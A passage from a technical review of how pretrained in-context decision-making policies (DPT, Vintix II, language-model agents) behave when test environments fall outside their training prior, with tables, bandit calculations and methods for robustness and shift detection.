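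More data helped up to about 30,000 levels, and larger networks helped up to about 30 million parameters. Training on eight or 12 tasks instead of one also helped, though the benefit levelled off and varied between test tasks.

To find out why the network did badly on some test tasks, Raparthy and colleagues measured how often it repeated the expert's action in states that the demonstration covered. They compared this rate with the network's return on eight new MiniHack tasks.

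| Test tasks | Repeats the expert's actions | Return | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | Often | High | The network uses the demonstration |
| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Rarely | Fairly high | Training included a smaller maze of the same kind |
| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | Often | Low | Small mistakes lead to states with no way back |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Rarely | Low | The network doesn't use the demonstration, and the training tasks are too different |

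So two of the four successes are on tasks that closely resemble a training task. River-Narrow and Memento-F4 are cases of history shift. The network imitates the expert well in states the expert visited, but its own mistakes lead it to states that no demonstration covers.

### Ten domains and 46 held-out tasks

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) scaled DPT up to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings. Its 928-million-parameter network was trained on about 710 million recorded steps.

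Robot control needs continuous actions, such as the forces on several joints. With squared loss, the ideal network would output an average of the plausible actions, which may be wrong in every environment, like the price of 1.38 in the earlier example. *Vintix II* avoids this with flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a sample. In training, the program draws noise $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the demonstrator's action $a^*$:

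$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*.$$

The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and the history as input and is trained to predict the direction $a^* - x_0$. At test time, it starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted directions to produce an action. If the fit is perfect, this action is a random draw from the distribution of $a^*$ given the history.

Polubarov and colleagues describe this as posterior sampling, but their data don't meet the conditions of the equivalence theorem. The histories come from demonstrators that had already learned each task, with varying amounts of noise added to their actions. These histories are not compliant, because the actions reveal what the demonstrator knows. Their evidence for posterior sampling is that the network's sampled actions become more concentrated as the history grows from zero to 500 steps. Almost any method that uses its history would behave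 this way, so this is weaker evidence than the tests by Chen and colleagues, which DPT failed.

The table gives the scores on test tasks when the network starts with an empty history. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the demonstrator's level.

| Domain | Training tasks | What is new in the test | Test tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark (turbine-like plants) | 16 | Setpoints of 80 to 100, after 0 to 75 in training | 5 | 1.0 on all |
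| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | 11 | Changed gravity and viscosity | 11 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 17 | New road maps | 4 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn (energy storage and use) | 20 | The last two months of the year | 4 | 0.8 on all |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 22 | New weather for the same building types | 11 | −0.1 to 1.2, median 0.9 |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | 9 | New systems | 3 | 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 |
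| Meta-World (robot arm) | 45 | New tasks | 5 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Kinetix (physics puzzles) | 42 | New puzzles | 6 | 1.0 on one, 0.0 to 0.4 on the rest |
| HumEnv (humanoid movement) | 12 | New poses and movements | 3 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | 15 | New tasks | 4 | −1.3 to 0.3 |

The 46 held-out tasks exclude the 11 MuJoCo variants but include a fifth Bi-DexHands task that the network could not attempt. Polubarov and colleagues scored this task as 0. The network has a separate input and output module for each format of observations and actions, and this task's format never occurred in training. For the same reason, the network can't be used in an entirely new domain.

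The type of change between training and test predicts the score well. In the first five domains, only the task's conditions changed, and the network scored at least 0.8 on 31 of 35 tests. In the last four domains, the task was new, and the network scored at least 0.8 on one of 18 tests. That test was a robot-arm puzzle, and the training set included three other arm puzzles.

The same contrast appears within a single domain, Meta-World. Each task had a fixed goal position during training, so Polubarov and colleagues could also test the 45 training tasks with new goal positions, much like the held-out squares in the dark room. The network scored 85% on these without demonstrations, 3% more than REGENT, an earlier model that retrieves similar situations from its demonstrations and had received 100 expert episodes per task. On the five new tasks, the best score was 0.6 and two scores were zero.

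### Missing information or missing skill

A policy can fail on a new task because it doesn't identify the task, or because it can't carry out the task even after identifying it. Polubarov and colleagues ran the network a second time with expert demonstrations in its history, which helps to separate these causes. In Meta-World, the scores for locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting a hand rose from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to between 0.9 and 1.0. The network had failed on those tasks mainly because it didn't gather the information it needed by itself. The scores for picking an object from a bin and closing a box stayed at zero.

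Demonstrations helped little elsewhere. Scores with demonstrations never exceeded 0.3 on any HumEnv or Bi-DexHands test task, and they stayed at 0.4 or below on five of the six Kinetix puzzles. The paper concludes that such models still explore poorly at test time, but these results suggest that better exploration alone would not be enough.

One Bi-DexHands result resembles what happens when a posterior excludes the truth. The network learned to close a door inward in training and scored 1.0 on that task. When it had to close a door outward, it scored −1.3, far worse than random play, and −1.2 with demonstrations. It may have treated the new door as the familiar one. Comparing its actions on the two doors would show whether it did, which the scores alone cannot.

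### Why the scores don't isolate the prior

A network can score low on a held-out task because the task is hard, rather than because of the shift. In HumEnv, the network scored below 0.5 on seven of the 12 training tasks, so it would probably have struggled with the three held-out tasks even if it had trained on them. In SinerGym, the worst test score, −0.1, is for one building in September under new weather. The network scored about the same, 0.0 and 0.1, for the same building and month under the two types of weather it had trained on. With demonstrations, all three scores rose to 0.7 or more, which suggests that September is hard to explore whatever the weather.

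In Kinetix, the network scored at least 0.8 on 35 of the 42 training puzzles, so its lower scores on the held-out puzzles are a real drop. But Polubarov and colleagues chose those puzzles partly because they were challenging, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than novelty.

The reference level also makes results hard to interpret. In CityLearn, the network scores 1.0 on every training month and 0.8 on every test month, but the demonstrator is an optimiser that plans each month with all of that month's data available in advance. If the data repeat exactly in every episode, the network could have memorised the plans for the training months. For a new month, no policy could be sure of matching the demonstrator without knowing the future. Some of the 0.2 gap may therefore come from the demonstrator's foresight, which even a network with the right prior would lack.

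In MuJoCo, by contrast, the score may overstate how well the network does. The demonstrator's return on the inverted pendulum is 1,000 under the original physics but only 222 under the changed physics, so the network's score of 0.8 under the changed physics means it came close to a policy that was doing badly. A policy trained on the changed pendulum might do far better, and the network would then score lower against that policy.

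The Industrial-Benchmark result is the clearest success outside the training range, because all five test setpoints are higher than any setpoint in training. However, it is unclear how much the network had to adapt. If a policy for setpoint 75 also does well at 100, the network could succeed without adapting. Running the setpoint-75 demonstrator at setpoint 100 would test this.

The domain averages hide some of the worst failures. Polubarov and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This makes the averages more stable but reduces the influence of very low scores. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the network scored −4.5 in ControlGym. Such failures also occur without any shift, since the network scored −17.5 on one ControlGym task from its own training set.

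Polubarov and colleagues expect more data to help. Their network trained on less than one recorded step per parameter, whereas studies of large foundation models found that around 20 tokens per parameter is best. But more steps from the same 209 tasks would mostly improve performance on those tasks. The results on new tasks suggest that the variety of training tasks separately limits how well the network handles new ones.

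### When nobody knows the prior

A language model can also make decisions by reading a description of the problem and a written history, then writing its next action. It originally learned from a vast collection of text, which includes descriptions of slot machines, puzzles, game transcripts, textbook chapters on bandits and code for Thompson sampling. Nobody chose a distribution of decision problems for this training, so although the model may behave as if it had a prior over them, there is no formula for $P(\gamma)$. Without one, researchers cannot compute a density ratio or check whether an environment lies inside the support.

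The implicit prior can also depend on how the task is worded. Five buttons in a game and five medical treatments can have the same reward distributions, but a language model may start with a different prior for each. The small networks in the earlier sections would receive the same input in both cases.

Observing a model's choices reveals only part of its prior. Before any data, priors with average rewards between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 100 both lead to a probability of 20% for each of five arms. They differ after the first reward. If there is no noise and arm 1 gives 0.9, the probability that another given arm is better is 10% under the narrower prior and 99% under the wider one. A researcher could use many such histories to learn which assumptions a model acts on, but a finite set of them can't establish which environments the model rules out.

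It is hard to call any test new, because the test material may already have been in the training text, a problem called contamination. Randomizing the parameters of each test solves only part of this problem. If a program draws five new average rewards for each test, no document can contain the answer, but documents can still contain the rules of the game and good strategies for it. A model that recalls a textbook algorithm may do well in a bandit that its later training never covered, and this is little evidence of how a learned prior performs under a shift.

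Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected tasks, so one part of its prior is visible. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, fine-tuned language models on synthetic records of interaction from tasks that require different exploration strategies. Their method, PAPRIKA, is meant to produce models that adapt to a new task using only the interaction history, without changing their weights. It also favours training tasks from which the model still has much to learn, because generating useful interactions takes more resources than updating the weights. They report that the learned abilities transfer to "entirely unseen tasks".

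For a language-model agent, "unseen" can only mean absent from the fine-tuning tasks. For example, a developer might fine-tune a language model on bandits with average rewards between 0 and 1, then test it on an arm that averages 1.4. This arm would lie outside the prior's support for a small network trained from scratch on the same bandits. But the language model's pretraining text almost certainly mentions payoffs above 1, so a good result would not show that the model can go beyond its prior.

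Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on the same test partly avoids this problem, because both versions were pretrained on the same text. If fine-tuning on one family of tasks improves results on another, the improvement must come from the fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning may have brought out a strategy the model had already learned, which is useful in practice but different from teaching it a new one.

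*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), a study of curiosity in language-model agents, fine-tunes three versions of one model, each on a different kind of task: work in a computer terminal, digital errands through programming interfaces, and software repair. Before this task-specific training, the model scored near zero, so the study attributes the later abilities to the fine-tuning data. Testing every version on every kind of task would compare each version's performance on the kind it was trained on with its performance on the other two. The training distributions overlap, however, because half of each mixture is the same general data on tool use.

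The study's method of collecting training records could also cause history shift. For each task, another language model makes five attempts, and a filter selects records that are correct and concise. Suppose a file is equally likely to be in either of two folders, and this model guesses which to open first. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five attempts opens the right folder first. If the filter keeps the shortest correct attempt, the first guess is right in nearly every training record. An agent trained on these records rarely sees an example of opening the empty folder and then trying the other one. It could also learn to treat its own first guess as evidence of where the file is, just as a bandit network can when its training histories always start near the best arm. This could reduce performance even on new tasks from the fine-tuning distribution, so a poor result on a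 different kind of task would not by itself show that the prior caused it.

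## How can the training prior or the deployed policy be made more robust?

Before training, developers can prepare for an unfamiliar environment by changing the prior or the training objective. After deployment, they can monitor the policy, replace it or update its weights. Most changes made before training somewhat reduce performance in ordinary environments, because a wider prior leaves more possibilities to rule out.

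### Heavier tails

A heavy-tailed prior includes distant environments without making them common, because its density falls slowly with distance from the centre. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) prove that such priors involve a trade-off. Their results concern networks that predict the next value in a sequence, where each task has a parameter $\theta$ with prior density $\pi(\theta)$.

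Heavier tails help the ideal predictor recognise distant tasks. After $T$ observations from the true task $\theta^*$, the average distance between the posterior's predictions and the true ones is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + \frac{\log T}{T}.$$

Under a Gaussian prior, $\log 1/\pi(\theta^*)$ grows with the square of the distance between $\theta^*$ and the prior's centre, but under a Student's t prior it grows only with the logarithm of that distance. The table compares the two priors for a single parameter, with both scaled to variance 1.

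| True parameter | $\log 1/\pi$, Gaussian | $\log 1/\pi$, Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

The heavy-tailed prior is slightly worse at 1 and 2 but much better at 6. For example, given a single observation of 6 with noise variance 1, the posterior mean is 3 under the Gaussian prior and about 5.2 under the t prior. If the prior assigns no probability to the true task or its neighbourhood, the error no longer shrinks to zero.

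Azizian and Hasan also use the density ratio to bound a trained network's loss on test tasks. For test tasks concentrated near $\theta^*$, this ratio is roughly proportional to $1/\pi(\theta^*)$. At $\theta^* = 6$, it is about 77,000 times larger for the Gaussian prior than for the t prior. The bound follows from the same one-line inequality as the regret bound, so it can be just as loose.

The disadvantage of heavy tails appears when the network trains on a limited number of tasks, $N$. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between its loss on the training tasks and its loss on new tasks from the same prior. If the bound has to hold with probability $1-\delta$ for a small $\delta$, it is of order

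$$\delta^{-1/q}\, L_T \cdot \frac{T^{1/2} + A_T\, T + B_T\, T^{3/2}}{N^{1/2}}.$$

$q$ is the order of the highest finite moment of the prior, so heavier tails mean a smaller $q$. $L_T$ measures how strongly the network's outputs depend on a single input, $A_T$ how strongly the task affects the data, and $B_T$ how strongly earlier values affect later ones. For a 1% failure probability, the factor $\delta^{-1/q}$ is 10 with 3 degrees of freedom ($q = 2$) and 1.7 with 10 degrees of freedom ($q = 9$).

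The number of tasks must therefore be much larger than the number of observations per task. Extra histories from the same tasks can only partly replace additional tasks, because the $A_T$ term shrinks only when $N$ grows.

Azizian and Hasan trained small transformers on linear regression with eight unknown coefficients and up to 64 examples. All the priors had the same variance. The test tasks came from a Gaussian distribution whose centre was shifted away from the prior's. With unlimited new training tasks, light-tailed priors gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavy-tailed priors for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage on distant tasks.

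The size of the trade-off depends on the problem. For a random process that drifts back towards its mean, heavy tails only slightly worsen performance on ordinary tasks. In another test, on processes with long memory, Azizian and Hasan cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500. This tripled the error for the process with the strongest memory and barely changed it for the one with the weakest.

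The regression results may have a simpler explanation than the theory. With 64 examples and the experiments' noise variance of 0.25, exact inference under a Gaussian prior has a squared error of about 0.036. For a coefficient vector of length 10, far from the prior's centre, shrinkage towards zero adds only about 0.002 to that error. The large errors on distant tasks must then come mostly from networks approximating exact inference badly there, and heavy tails may help by providing distant training examples. But a wider Gaussian prior should also provide more distant examples, and varying its variance changed only the error on ordinary tasks.

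Azizian and Hasan also tried giving rare training tasks more weight in the loss, so that all parts of the observed range counted about equally. Reweighting can't add tasks that the training set lacks. It helped slightly at large shifts when the prior was a t distribution and had almost no effect with other priors.

A prior with heavier tails may not make a decision-making policy explore more. Suppose a policy in the 20-armed bandit has found an arm that averages 1.67. An untried arm is better with probability 4.7% under the Gaussian prior and 3.1% under the t prior, so an ideal DPT would try it less often with heavier tails. But if one pull revealed the untried arm's average, the expected gain for each remaining round would rise from 0.020 to 0.032, so a policy that maximised reward would have more reason to explore. Azizian and Hasan ran no decision experiments that could show how a trained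 policy behaves.

### Broad priors and mixtures

Developers can also widen the range of training environments. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a vast range of simulated tasks, and its performance improved as the training distribution became richer. This result supports broad training but doesn't measure how much broad training lowers performance in any one kind of environment.

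Widening the prior makes ordinary environments rarer in training. If the training averages in the five-armed running example range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, only one training environment in $3^5 = 243$ has all five averages in the old range, or about 410 out of 100,000. For an ideal network, the wider prior adds at most $\log 243 \approx 5.5$ to the total log loss of its reward forecasts in such an environment.

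The policy also explores more. After learning that one arm averages 0.9, it gives each untried arm a 37% chance of being better, compared with 10% under the narrow prior. But trying each of the other four arms once adds only about 1.7 to regret, whereas the narrow prior led to a regret of 62 over 500 rounds in the earlier example with two arms below its range. A broad prior adds more regret when there are many arms and few rounds, as in the 20-armed bandit with 100 rounds.

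Training on a mixture of structured families can make the prior more robust with little effect on performance in ordinary environments. A developer might keep 99% of training environments as they are and draw the remaining 1% from a different family, such as pricing problems with curved demand. For an ideal forecaster, this adds at most about 0.01 nats to the total log loss in ordinary environments. In the rare family, the total log loss is at most about 4.6 nats higher than if the forecaster had known the family in advance.

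The regression result of Ma and colleagues also supports training on mixtures, because a sufficiently large and well-trained network keeps its faster convergence rate on smooth functions even if the training data also includes rough ones.

Decisions can suffer when the training mixture gives a family of tasks little weight. In the two-armed problem where regret grows with $\sqrt{1/p}$, a prior probability $p$ of 1% can multiply regret by about ten. A real network also needs enough examples from the rare family to generalize across it rather than memorize individual tasks. A mixture protects only against the families that the developer thought to include.

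### Training against the worst environments

Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers can let training look for environments where the policy does badly. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes the usual form of this approach, unsupervised environment design. One program proposes environments with high regret and another trains the policy on them. If the process converges, the result is the policy with the smallest maximum regret,

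$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\gamma}\; \text{Regret}(\pi, \gamma).$$

Regret is a better target than reward for robust training, because the environment with the lowest reward may be one in which no policy can do well. Regret is usually hard to compute because the best policy is unknown, but in a bandit simulator it can be computed from the arms' known expected rewards.

The minimax policy does not depend on how common each environment is. In the earlier two-environment bandit, suppose A makes up 90% of environments. Posterior sampling has an expected first-round regret of 0.03 in A and 0.27 in B, for an average of 0.054. The minimax policy for first-round regret picks each of the two good arms half the time, so its expected regret is 0.15 in both environments. This is lower than posterior sampling's regret in B, but almost three times its average.

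A less extreme objective than the worst case is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. It becomes the ordinary average at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The CVaR of regret at $\alpha = 1/C$ equals the highest average regret under any test distribution whose density ratio to the training prior is at most $C$. Training on the worst 1 in 32 environments therefore prepares a policy for every shift up to a density ratio of 32, but not for environments outside the prior's support.

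*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies this objective to the return and compares two ways to train for it. Training on only the lowest-return tasks in each batch worked in a navigation problem but failed completely in continuous control, because it throws away most of the data. The other method, RoML, learns which tasks have low returns and generates more of them. It improved returns on the hardest tasks in both settings, and in some experiments it also raised the average return.

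*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) also found that robust training did not lower the average return. It uses MAML, which learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task, so the weights change at test time. In a navigation problem with 80 test goals, robust training raised the average return from −21.1 to −19.2 and the return on the worst half of the goals from −29.2 to −28.4. The improvement on the worst half is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so the evidence that robust training made the policy robust is weaker than the evidence that it did no harm.

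These methods help outside the training range only if the program can generate environments there. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) learn a model of how rewards or dynamics vary between training tasks and use it to generate new tasks, such as reaching goals farther from the starting point. They then train on the task distribution on which the policy performs worst, within a chosen distance of the original distribution.

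Their simplified theory shows the cost to ordinary tasks. An agent searches for an unknown goal, checks one location per episode, and returns to the goal once it has found it. Applied to a room with 80 training goals and 20 other possible goals, the theory gives these search times:

| Share of goals outside the training set that the policy prepares for | Episodes to find a training goal | Episodes to find another goal |
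|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Never finds it |
| 10% | 93 | 140 |
| 20% or more | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for a 10% share makes the search for familiar goals 17% longer. In experiments on four simulated control problems, a policy trained for large shifts also did worse than a less cautious one when the actual shift was small.

### Rewarding uncertain actions during training

*In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) leaves the prior unchanged and modifies DPT's loss. Its method, the Prediction-Powered Transformer (PPT), is meant to make the policy explore more, whereas adding the model's own histories to training addresses history shift.

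1. A second network reads the history and predicts every arm's average reward. It trains on the squared error between its predictions and the true averages, which the simulator knows.
2. The policy network receives these predictions as an extra input.
3. The policy's loss is the usual cross-entropy minus a bonus for putting probability on arms whose averages the second network predicts badly:

$$-\log p(a^*) - \lambda \sum_j p_j\,(\hat\mu_j - \mu_j)^2.$$

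Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the predicted average of arm $j$, $\mu_j$ is the true one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. At test time, both networks run with frozen weights and no longer need the true averages.

The effect on an ideal network follows from the loss. If the second network predicts posterior means, its expected squared error for arm $j$ is the posterior variance $v_j$. Let $q_j$ again be the posterior probability that arm $j$ is the best. For arms with positive $q_j$, minimising the expected loss gives

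$$p_j = \frac{q_j}{c - \lambda v_j},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\lambda = 0$, this is posterior sampling. Suppose a well-known arm has a 90% chance of being the best and a variance of 0.001, and another arm has a 10% chance and a variance of 0.05. With $\lambda = 10$, the policy pulls the uncertain arm 17% of the time instead of 10%. With $\lambda = 200$, one of the values Yang and Chen tested, it would do so 91% of the time if rewards had this scale.

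With Gaussian rewards, the posterior variance depends mainly on how often the policy has pulled an arm, not on whether the rewards are surprising, so the bonus doesn't detect a shift. PPT therefore also explores more in ordinary environments, where the extra exploration may be unnecessary.

Yang and Chen compared PPT with DPT on Gaussian bandits while increasing the reward noise. They used "ideal" training data, from exploratory policies, and "tricky" data, with long histories that mostly follow an expert. PPT's regret rose more slowly than DPT's with both kinds of data. PPT's advantage was small with ideal data and larger with tricky data, but it shrank toward zero as the test variance rose beyond 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, PPT behaved much like DPT, so the extra input alone doesn't explain the gain.

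A slower rise in regret as noise increases is an imperfect measure of robustness. The regret of random play doesn't depend on the noise, so a policy that explores more can have a flatter curve without performing better. Total regret at each noise level is a better measure, ideally compared with that of a DPT trained at the same level. The tests also change only the noise, which hurts performance less than moving the average rewards outside the training range.

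PPT takes about twice as much computation as DPT, in training and in use, and too large a $\lambda$ can prevent training from converging. Yang and Chen don't consider it a complete solution, because better training data matter more.

### Detecting an improbable history

A developer who can't anticipate every shift could monitor the deployed policy's history. One test compares how well the training prior and a broader prior predict the observed rewards:

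$$E_t = \frac{\text{probability density of the rewards under the broader prior}}{\text{probability density of the rewards under the training prior}}.$$

If the environment comes from the training prior, the average of $E_t$ is 1 in every round. By Ville's inequality, $E_t$ then has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100, however long the run, so an alarm at that threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

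This test can detect a mismatch within a few pulls. Suppose an arm's true average reward is 1.4, the training prior allows averages from 0 to 1, and the broader prior allows −1 to 2. If the observed average is also 1.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the observed rewards are about 87 times as likely under the broader prior as under the training prior after four pulls, and about 230 times as likely after five.

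Surprising rewards can trigger an alarm even when the policy still chooses well. If the arm that triggered the alarm is the best one and the others average below 0.9, the policy already chooses correctly. When the noise doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, about six rewards from an arm with a known average are enough to trigger a similar alarm, although the policy can still find the best arm.

A missed alarm is a more serious problem, because an alarm can only use data that the policy collects. The seller who always charges 1.5 sees sales that fit both demand curves perfectly, so no alarm sounds and the losses continue. The policy must therefore explore to detect a mismatch as well as to learn.

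A standard DPT outputs action probabilities but doesn't predict rewards, so it can't compute the ratio. In a simple bandit, a separate program can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Harder problems would need a trained reward predictor, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar histories. Yang and Chen's second network could provide rough reward predictions for such a test, but they don't use it for that purpose.

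### Falling back or choosing another policy

After an alarm, the system could switch to a cold-start algorithm. In the earlier example with two arms that average −0.6 and −0.3, an ideal DPT trained on averages from 0 to 1 has a regret of 62 over 500 rounds. Two pulls of the worse arm are usually enough to trigger the alarm, which should happen within about ten rounds, with a regret of at most 3 by then. An efficient cold-start algorithm that knows the noise level would then add about 4. In ordinary environments, the fallback runs at most 1% of the time, so it adds little regret.

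These figures are calculations, not experimental results. Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used cold-start algorithms only as competitors, not as fallbacks.

Ajay and colleagues tested a related idea, choosing policies by their reward rather than by how surprising the history is. They train several policies, each for a different size of shift. At deployment, Thompson sampling treats each policy as a bandit arm, runs the chosen policy for a group of episodes on one task, and uses the total reward to update its estimate for that policy. The theory supports having several policies, because regret rises when a policy was trained for a shift much larger or smaller than the actual one.

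After 250 such groups, this method outperformed three standard methods on shifted tasks, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. It matched or beat them on the original training distribution. However, the selection process needs many tasks from the same shifted distribution, so the method is better suited to a robot that will work in a new building for months than to a seller with one product and 100 sales.

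### Updating the weights

DPT's weights are hard to update on data from a real environment because its training labels are the optimal actions, which nobody knows there. A developer would have to train on rewards instead or estimate the labels. In a single environment, the network already receives the whole history as input, so updating the weights on that history adds no evidence, though it could still help if it corrected a wrong assumption in the network. Updating on data from many environments in the new distribution amounts to learning a new prior.

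Ajay and colleagues tested this approach by giving the three competing methods further training on the same number of test episodes that their own method used to select a policy. The competing methods still did worse. This suggests that choosing among prepared policies can make better use of limited data than retraining, but the competing methods also lacked the robust training, which may explain much of the difference.

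*METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40% higher than other methods on robot-arm task families from Meta-World absent from training. The paper attributes the result to a learned way of adapting with a long memory. Because the paper compares whole methods, the margin doesn't show how much updating the weights would contribute.

### The price of misjudging the shift

Each of these methods needs an assumption about how far the test environment may differ from training, such as the width of the prior, the range of shifts in worst-case training or the broader prior behind an alarm. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such an assumption is wrong. The learner has old rewards from a related bandit, like a farmer who has yields from one field and must choose fertilisers for another. The learner assumes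 that each arm's average reward has changed by less than a known amount $L_a$.

Their algorithm, KL-UCB-Transfer, gives each arm an optimistic estimate and pulls the arm with the highest one. The estimate is the largest $\mu$ that satisfies

$$N_a\,\mathcal{K}(\hat\nu_a, \mu) + N'_a\,\mathcal{K}(\hat\nu'_a, \mu - L_a) \le \ln t + \ln\ln t.$$

$N_a$ and $N'_a$ are the numbers of new and old rewards, and $\hat\nu_a$ and $\hat\nu'_a$ are their observed distributions. $\mathcal{K}(\nu, \mu)$ measures how much evidence each reward from $\nu$ provides against an average above $\mu$. Old rewards therefore provide evidence only against averages more than $L_a$ above the old average.

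In one simulation by Prevost and colleagues, the best arm averages 0.6 and the next best averages 0.5. The learner has 500 old rewards per arm, assumes the averages have changed by less than 0.05, and plays 100,000 rounds. Only the best arm's old average varies between runs.

| Old average of the best arm | Old average plus 0.05 | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Logarithmic regret with the best constant | Less regret than without old data |
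| 0.49 | 0.54 | Logarithmic regret with a worse constant | Still less regret than without old data |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | None | Linear regret |

When the assumption is correct, the old data reduce the required pulls of the second arm by roughly 70%, under a Gaussian approximation for $\mathcal{K}$. With the mild error, the guarantee allows about six times as many pulls as it would without old data. The simulation did better than this guarantee because the old rewards from the second arm were still useful.

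With the severe error, even the optimistic estimate for the best arm is too low. The learner pulls the second arm in almost every round, for a regret of about 10,000, and rarely collects the data that would correct the mistake. The theorem no longer gives a guarantee here, though it doesn't prove that regret is linear. Prevost and colleagues note that the usual logarithmic rate eventually returns if the number of old rewards stays bounded, because the right-hand side of the inequality keeps growing.

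By the same Gaussian approximation, the learner would take about 130,000 rounds to recover and switch to the best arm, which is soon after the simulation ends. With 1,000 misleading rewards per arm instead of 500, it would take around three billion rounds. The severe error did much less damage when a learning algorithm had collected the old data over 2,000 rounds, because the arm with the old average of 0.40 then had few rewards.

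Logarithmic regret is at risk only when the old data underrate the best arm by more than the assumed amount, $L_a$. A larger $L_a$ protects against this but makes the old data less useful. Prevost and colleagues also prove that the assumption can't be dropped, because an algorithm that keeps regret below every positive power of $T$ for any size of shift can't use old data to improve on the standard logarithmic rate. This result applies to very long runs, so old data could still reduce regret early on.

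These thresholds don't carry over directly to pretrained policies, whose prior comes from many environments instead of one. But a frozen policy can be worse off than KL-UCB-Transfer. The $\ln t$ term eventually makes that algorithm try an arm that its old data ruled out. An ideal DPT has no such term, so it will never pull an arm unless that arm is the best in at least one environment in its prior.
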